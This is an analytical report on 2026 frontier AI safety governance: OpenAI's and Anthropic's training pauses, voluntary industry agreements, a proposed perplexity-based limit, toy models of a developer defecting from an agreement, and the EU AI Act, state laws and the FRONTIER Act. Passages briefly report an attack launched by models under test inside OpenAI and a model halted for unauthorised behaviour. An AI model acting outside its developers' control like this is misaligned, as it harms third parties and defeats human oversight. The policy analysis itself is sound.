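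While training was still on hold, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is OpenAI's clearest case of restraint that year, because a release was already planned and customers would presumably have paid for the model. However, OpenAI kept its place in the market because it could still sell the first Astra.

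### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei denied that any incident had caused Anthropic's delay. The company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers and users intend. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security work, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

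Amodei explains in a footnote that smaller experiments continue and will let Anthropic "make up some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company will therefore lose less time than the delay to the pretraining run, but it has not disclosed how much less.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, compares the wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests the law should require of all developers.

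The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast, 14 days of work with the old model would take 9.3 days with the new one. They would therefore lose under five days per generation. A 60-day wait would lose them 20 days, and a 90-day wait 30. If new models begin to speed up research much more than this, the loss will approach the full length of the wait. The wait also gives staff time to examine the new model before it influences the next one, but two weeks is not long for that, since OpenAI needed almost as long just to repair its defences in September.

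### How far apart the companies are

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most in most cases, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead.

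METR had estimated in its review that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A rival moving at that pace could make as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in twelve a year earlier. Rodriguez expects that companies that pause alone will fall even further behind in the future. If a rival's AI systems did all its research, a company that stopped for a month might fall several months behind, and the rival would keep getting faster.

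This argument is sound if the rival keeps working at full speed and the paused company stops entirely, but neither was quite true in 2026. OpenAI ran smaller experiments during its August pause, Anthropic did the same in the autumn, and both companies had reasons to fear accidents of their own.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, during OpenAI's second pause, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month. Both companies had presumably trained those models well before OpenAI stopped, so the dates don't show that either took advantage of the pause. OpenAI resumed training about a month before Anthropic's postponed run was due to start. Rojas reported in early December that OpenAI and Google were still updating their models frequently, although his Google example is a product feature. The day before Amodei's announcement, as Constantin notes, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement,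 the practice Anthropic was about to start slowing, for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The release came too early to be a reaction to the American pauses. A Chinese developer that was 6 to 12 months behind would need several such pauses to catch up.

The two companies that slowed down are among the leaders and did so repeatedly, so this is not a race to the bottom. It does fit the race model's claim that the size of a leader's lead limits how safe it can be and still stay ahead. Each training pause with a known length was shorter than the few months that Amodei thinks usually separate the leading American companies. The companies' behaviour cannot show what either would do if making a model safe took a year.

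### Delaying training and delaying release

News reports often treated three separate steps by Anthropic as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week pause in releasing the latest model, but the six weeks apply to a training run that had not begun. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its filters against misuse were not good enough. That pause has no fixed length. Anthropic had also delayed giving all its staff access to one frontier model.

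Delaying a release and pausing risky training protect against different dangers. The Hugging Face attack came from models under test inside OpenAI, so a stricter threshold for release would not have prevented it. Stopping risky training did remove that danger for as long as the pause lasted. Each company's risk of such an accident adds to the total, so a company that stops lowers the total even if the others carry on. This is the best argument for slowing down alone, and it holds unless a careless rival uses the time to gain a lasting lead.

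A delay in training helps against deliberate misuse only if it delays when the public first gets the capability. Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone that date by six weeks if its nearest rival were three months behind, by three weeks if the rival were three weeks behind, and not at all if the rival were already ahead. Any of these might be true of the model Anthropic postponed, since no outsider knows when rivals will finish theirs.

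A delayed release is easier to judge in principle, because the model exists, but Anthropic left out the most useful facts, including which models it delayed. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Fable 5.2 may have been one of the launches it had pushed back while improving its filters, in which case the pause had already ended for that model. Or the pause may have begun later and still have been keeping a stronger model, which nobody outside the company has seen, from the public.

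### What investors and outsiders could see

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, and ABC News reported that they closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. Investors did not punish the company that day, but it had been public for only 11 days, and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. The rise might reflect relief that no accident had forced the delay, or a general recovery in a new and volatile stock. Unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated over the weekend. Testing whether shareholders tolerate caution would take a longer delay, with customers leaving for a rival.

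Nolan writes that Anthropic also faced pressure from critics. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. An announcement that addressed their concerns was useful to Anthropic whether or not the delay made its next model safer.

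Outsiders cannot check whether the run would have started in November, so they cannot tell how much of the delay was for safety. Large training runs also slip because chips arrive late or experiments fail. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the time to set up new computing systems that protect model weights better. If those systems would have held up the run anyway, the delay was partly due to the time needed to set them up.

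Some people are now in a position to tell the difference. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's earlier review, which shows the limits of this access. The race model gives some support for keeping capability secret but none for keeping safety work secret, and other companies would need to know whether a rival had really stopped a training run before they stopped their own.

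## Voluntary agreements between developers

A developer that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, but the risk is smaller if they promise to slow down too. In 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a first set of promises to the American government, which the White House published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Several more agreements and proposals have followed. How far each one can raise the effective threshold depends on who joins, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens to developers that stay out or break their promises.

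| Agreement or proposal | Who is in it | What it requires | Who checks | Cost of staying out or defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | a published safety framework, with limits the company sets itself | nobody in particular | bad publicity |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | six American companies | internal controls and outside audits | an auditor the company hires | no legal penalty |
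| Industry standards body, proposed July 2026 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | tests before release, reports of incidents | auditors the body certifies | not yet settled |
| Paris call, November 2026 | ten companies and six governments | some independent testing, early warnings, shutdown of systems that go wrong | unclear | unclear |
| Shared limits, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, 22 November 2026 | nobody yet | no development past a limit until monitoring improves | not specified | not specified |

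### The promise made at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The Chinese signatories were Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would assess severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company chose its own level, so a company could set a very tolerant limit and still fully comply.

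All twelve companies in METR's 2025 survey of safety policies had signed at Seoul, so by this rough count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published the policy they promised. Three of the twelve policies left out the hardest part of the promise, the conditions for halting a release. The other eight signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and all three Chinese companies. Some of them may have published policies that METR did not count, or published them after the survey.

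The deadline led Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to publish their first frameworks in the days around the Paris summit, but it had less effect on the developers most likely to set the effective threshold. Anyone can download Zhipu's GLM models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, which also publish strong open models, never signed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text, each company committed to

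1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems,
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to get faults fixed,
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls, and
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

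None of the four steps sets a threshold for release. A company could find that a model is dangerous, have an auditor confirm that its monitoring works, report both facts to its board and release the model anyway. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so six auditors could apply six standards. Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, wrote in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors.

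The accord is voluntary, though the administration called it "morally binding," as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory that ignored the accord might still face a claim from regulators, under American consumer law, that it had misled its customers, but a company that never signed would not.

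On 3 December, the companies agreed on deadlines with the White House, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, they are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, they will also coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they stressed the need for auditing standards. If the companies write those standards together, the accord could gain a common standard for audits, but it would still lack one for release.

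### A standards body for the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a stronger arrangement (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 14 July 2026). He wanted a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of a federal agency. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, a set of benchmarks would determine which models count as "frontier", and developers would share those models with the body 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber, biological and other threats and try to get around the models' safeguards. Start-ups and academics with weaker models would be exempt.

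Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. A developer that declined to join would then lose its American customers, a penalty that the Seoul commitments and the accord lack. ITPro doubted that foreign companies, particularly Chinese ones, would submit to an American body. The threat would indeed be weak for a company with few American customers, and it would do little to stop people downloading a foreign model's weights.

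Hassabis's essay led to talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by late September the companies planned to launch the authority without government oversight, at the end of the year or early in 2027. The report relies on unnamed sources, but OpenAI has confirmed it was working with the other two on the idea. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers had not been settled, and without the government it could not keep an untested model off the American market.

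Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the standards body but signed the accord two months later and praised it. The accord may have attracted all six companies because it left each free to decide what to release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and six other companies joined the Paris call, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. AISI, the British government's testing institute, is offering its expertise for voluntary best practice and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements.

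### A shared limit measured by perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a point beyond which none of them will develop more capable models until they can monitor such models better. In his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes measuring that point partly by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text.

Suppose a text has *N* tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads, and the model gives the *i*-th token, before seeing it, the probability *p*ᵢ. Its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is

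*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N),

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. If the model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, then *L* is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI published its own scores, measured on a fixed sample of company code it had kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI saw at each level. The last column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

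| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| below 0.80 | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | over 45% |
| about 0.76 | answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | not yet reached; Pachocki expects new abilities but cannot name them | about 50% |

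Pachocki suggests that developers could pass the limit after reaching a milestone such as building a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. Because the limit would apply to development, it could also prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the Hugging Face attack, that a release threshold would not prevent.

Perplexity has advantages as a common trigger. Developers can measure it during training, before anyone uses the model. It keeps falling after ordinary tests have become too easy to distinguish models. It also reflects gains from better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, considers it a much better basis for pacing than computing power.

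This measure misses a great deal, however. In the list of drawbacks quoted by Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki admits that teaching a model to reason step by step sharply increases its abilities but leaves its perplexity unchanged. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If he is right, nobody knows whether a limit of 0.70 would come too early or too late.

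A company trying to avoid reaching such a limit has an incentive to make its model look worse. Training on the test text, the usual way to cheat on a benchmark, would lower the model's loss per token and bring the company closer to the limit. The company could instead raise its loss per token by using longer tokens. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the text into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. A limit of 0.90 would stop only the first company. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would close this loophole.

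Other ways of gaming the measure are harder to prevent. Since the test text is code, a company could train on less code, though its product would then be worse for programmers. It could also, with little drawback, do more of its work in the later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. The "other measurements" Pachocki mentions could include tests that would catch this, but he does not say which ones.

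Pachocki's proposal is so far only an invitation. It sets no first limit or date, and Microsoft's AI chief has said that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards that the accord's signatories have promised to develop.

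### Four join and one stays out

Suppose five developers, F, G, H, J and K, are each building a system with the same worrying capability. F finishes at month 0, G at month 1, H at month 2, J at month 3 and K at month 7. Without an agreement, each would spend one month on checks, and the public would get the capability from F at month 1. The developers are considering a common standard that takes twelve months of work to meet. Any developer that stays out would still spend only one month on checks.

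| Who stays out | Its lag behind F | First public access | Delay gained by the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | – | month 12 | 11 months |
| K | 7 months | month 8 | 7 months |
| J | 3 months | month 4 | 3 months |
| H | 2 months | month 3 | 2 months |
| G | 1 month | month 2 | 1 month |
| F | none | month 1 | none |

If one developer stays out, the agreement delays first access by the time that developer needs to catch up, to a maximum of the eleven extra months that the bar requires. If K stays out, the delay is seven months. Raising the common bar to 24 months would not lengthen it, because the effective threshold is still K's single month of checks. The agreement therefore achieves its full delay if the developer outside is at least eleven months behind, and no delay if it is the leader.

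A seven-month delay may be well worth having if somebody uses the time. Landolt and colleagues' estimates for Mythos Preview imply that patching takes about 19 weeks, with ten for defenders to ship a patch and another nine for users to install it. If F and the others let defenders use their systems privately, seven months is long enough for that, but the three-month delay with J outside the agreement is not. The delay could also give governments time to prepare, or researchers time to finish a monitoring tool that K could then adopt.

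After month 8 the agreement does little against deliberate misuse, but it still protects people from accidents. If K has 5% of the users, the other 95% are using systems that meet the common bar, or waiting for them. If the capability does more good than harm, the seven-month delay is simply a loss to everyone who would have used it.

The agreement may also lengthen K's lag, because K can't learn from systems the others have not released, or shorten it, if engineers and investors who are tired of waiting move to K.

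### The gain from staying out

Suppose the market is worth 100 a month, split equally among the developers selling at the time, and we count what K would earn up to month 24.

| | K sells from | K earns | F earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | month 8 | 320 | 603 |
| All five join | month 19 | 100 | 383 |
| K stays out, the others join | month 8 | 688 | 288 |

Without an agreement, K would have been last to the market. The others' caution leaves it the only seller from month 8 to month 12, which earns it 400. K earns nearly seven times as much outside the agreement as inside, so only a penalty of more than 588 would make the agreement more profitable for it. F, which gives up the most, would earn less than half of what it would have with no agreement.

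The other four could adopt a competitor clause for the whole group, agreeing in advance that their promises lapse as soon as an outsider releases a comparable system. If all four then released at month 8 too, K would earn 320, the same as with no agreement, and F would also earn 320 rather than 288. K would have no head start, but it would still earn more than by joining. After the lapse, the members' users, who are most of the public, would also lose their protection against accidents.

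Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, someone who could act alone should defer to the group, so K should wait. But the principle assumes that K wants what is best for everyone and disagrees only about what that is. If K wants the 688, only something outside the agreement can make joining the better choice, such as large customers who refuse to buy untested systems, cloud providers who refuse to host them, or binding rules.

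### Checking a rival's word

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its tests were thorough or whether a training run stopped at the agreed limit. A developer that suspects its rivals of quietly continuing has a reason to continue too. An agreement on development, like Pachocki's, therefore needs more intrusive checking than an agreement on release.

Amodei wants other AI companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic gives METR, so that the evaluators can verify that the companies keep their commitments. Musk has suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them and could learn trade secrets during testing.

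In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She said they also need common measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the people affected, and a requirement that companies fix the faults. Of the agreements so far, the accord comes closest to requiring fixes, because it makes a board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed, but that committee is part of the company it oversees.

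### Safety agreements and competition law

When rivals agree to hold back a product, competition authorities normally suspect them of trying to keep prices up. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive is not always a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had forbidden one another to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. The case concerned prices, so it does not settle how a court would treat a joint pause. But if four leading AI companies promised not to release a product for a year, they would have to show how their agreement differed from the engineers'.

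Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris call, which supports his claim that he is not against agreements as such. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models addresses part of the objection, but a company that caught up with the frontier would still face tests that its established rivals had designed and paid for.

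The companies can lower the legal risk by agreeing on how to test models and report incidents while leaving each company to decide when to release. Government supervision would also help, since American courts have sometimes shielded self-regulation by financial firms when a federal agency oversees it. Under its September plan, the Standards Authority would have no such supervision, so its members have a legal reason to avoid the joint delays that would do most to raise the effective threshold.

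## Minimum standards in law and whom they reach

Amodei welcomed the White House accord, but he argues that one company backing out of its voluntary promises is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company can't back out of a law that covers it, but a law directly raises the effective threshold only if it covers the least cautious developer and sets a safety level that developer must meet.

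Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law as of early December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The existing rules for the most capable models come from the European Union and three American states. Coverage mostly depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which roughly tracks its ability and is known to the developer before release.

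| Law | Who it covers | Duties before release | Sanction | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | models offered in the EU and trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, plus others that the Commission designates | test the model, assess and reduce its serious risks, protect it against theft | up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
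| California, SB 53 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | publish a safety policy and follow it; publish a report on each new model | up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | much the same as California | much the same as California | up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

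Illinois has the third state law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, groups it with the California and New York laws as a closely related frontier safety statute.

### Publishing a policy or meeting a standard

Under the California law, a large developer chooses its own risk thresholds, publishes them and must then keep to them. If developer C from the earlier example wrote that it would release any model without waiting, and did so, it would comply. The law doesn't require a company with a weak policy to strengthen it, but the state's attorney general can sue a company that ignores its own policy. Customers and journalists can also see which company has the weakest policy, and their pressure might lead that company to adopt a stricter one.

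Making a policy enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "the baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU, and keeps its separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also wrote a second document for SB 53, which led thezvi to complain that the company will submit one version for the law and another "for real".

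In its legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company decides what is acceptable. In 2024 California's legislature tried to take that decision away from companies with SB 1047, a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied only to the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

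The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a minimum level of safety. A provider must reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can order it to do more, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so its effect on a careless developer depends on what the Commission is willing to order.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign the Code. The Code expects outside testing, but a company can skip it if its new model is at least as safe as a reference model. The company must know the reference model's workings and safeguards well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model must also have gone through the Code's own assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025.

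A company seldom knows enough about a rival's hosted model to use it for comparison, so in practice it will mostly compare its new models with its own older ones. A careless release by a competitor therefore doesn't lower the standard. Small changes from one model to the next still could, if each model counts as similar to the last within the margin of error.

OpenAI's legal document treats rivals differently depending on the risk. For biological and chemical risk, it keeps the Preparedness Framework's fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. For hacking, its lowest tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and those resources grow whenever someone publishes a capable model.

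### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would place developers in three tiers, each including the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
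|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents |
| Large | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | publish a safety policy and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
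| Very large | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | let a licensed verifier assess whether the safeguards are good enough |

Only the top tier faces an outside judgement of whether its models are safe enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts safeguards as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is a lenient test for a very useful model. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The company and its customers would get most of the benefits, while the harm could fall on anyone.

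Verifiers would tell a company what to correct, and regulations would state when it must make the corrections, but the office's summary doesn't list a verifier's approval as a condition of release. A company just below the top tier wouldn't need a verifier. If it had $4 billion in revenue over three years and a lax safety policy, it would have to publish the policy and pass an audit showing that it had followed the policy. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for these policies. The requirements could raise the lowest standard if they specify how much protection a policy must achieve, but would do little if they only list the subjects it must cover.

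One power in the bill would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order could take effect without warning if there was no time to give one, and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

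For a hosted model, such an order could work even after release, because the provider can switch the model off. For an open-weight model, the order has to come before release. A developer may publish its report on the day it deploys the model, so the government might learn that a smaller company's open-weight model is dangerous only when people are already downloading it. Very large developers would have a verifier with access at any time, so early warnings are more likely about models from the companies that already test the most.

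The bill also limits how far a developer can defend itself by citing rivals' models. It excludes risk from information only if people can already find similar information outside foundation models. California's law has a similar exclusion. Another clause weakens this limit because it counts help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that a downloadable rival had made the help public.

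Fines matter only if they are large compared with what a company gains by ignoring the rule. In the earlier example of five developers, suppose the whole market is worth $1 billion a month. Developer K, alone on the market for four months because the others are waiting, takes in about $33 million a day. California's largest fine for one violation equals roughly 45 minutes of K's sales. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine, up to $1 million a day per violation, would take about 3% of K's daily sales. Its fine for defying an emergency order, up to $10 million a day, would take less than a third. These fines would take a larger share of K's profits than of its sales, and wilful defiance of an order would also be a crime.

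### A national floor or a national ceiling

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to publish information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still pass laws about the companies and people who use AI, about children and about their own purchases. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead make the federal standards a minimum, so state laws that protect people more would survive. She had not yet published the full text.

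*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't signed on to the changes. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but it will lapse unless Congress passes it before new members take their seats in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, under a Republican president who has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain for this reason.

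A weak federal law would set the standard for the whole country if it were a ceiling, but if it were a floor, the strictest large state might set the standard instead, since a company would rather build one version of a hosted model than fifty. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, objects that differing state rules are costly, above all for smaller businesses, and may drive some services out of strict states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. That would give Schruers a single standard, though perhaps a stricter one than his members want. A floor also leaves open who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State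 AI* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's five principles

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to issue the order. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

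The draft was based on a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would cover developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up that gives its models away could therefore still be covered if it spends enough on research.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's, on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, which makes the strength of this draft important. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was "pretty reasonable" and went further than what other leading laboratories had offered, but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz,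 on his blog thezvi, found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

Both bills would also reduce the federal government's power to restrict models. In June, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's draft would bar every agency except Commerce from seeking a suspension, and the FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary's emergency order the only federal way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Clear procedures protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a very demanding test for issuing an order could leave the government with less power over a careless developer than it has now.

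Amodei accepted that his company could have handled the draft better, and on 30 November he published five principles that go further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest summary of them. For companies at or near the frontier, the law should

1. require risk assessments when a company starts to train or use a new frontier model internally, as well as when it releases one,
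2. require tests and audits by the government or by testers it licenses, and let the authorities block release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable,
3. give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees,
4. make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, with a regulator able to extend the wait, and
5. let the authorities block training or deployment when a model reaches a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

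The last principle would be a full minimum standard, because a company that didn't meet it couldn't go ahead, whatever its own policy said. It also drops the imminent-disaster test in Anthropic's draft. Amodei has yet to name the capability levels or the safeguards each should require.

Amodei now writes that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the safety rules. Otherwise, a weak minimum standard could protect careless companies from liability and give them less reason to do more than the law required.

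Anthropic itself is adopting a wait of only 14 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on laboratories to keep pace, and says Anthropic may lengthen it over time. If a law imposed 60 days on everyone near the frontier, no American company would lose ground to another by waiting. But outsiders can't see which model a laboratory uses for its research, so a regulator could enforce the wait only by having people inside the laboratory. The fourth principle therefore depends on the third.

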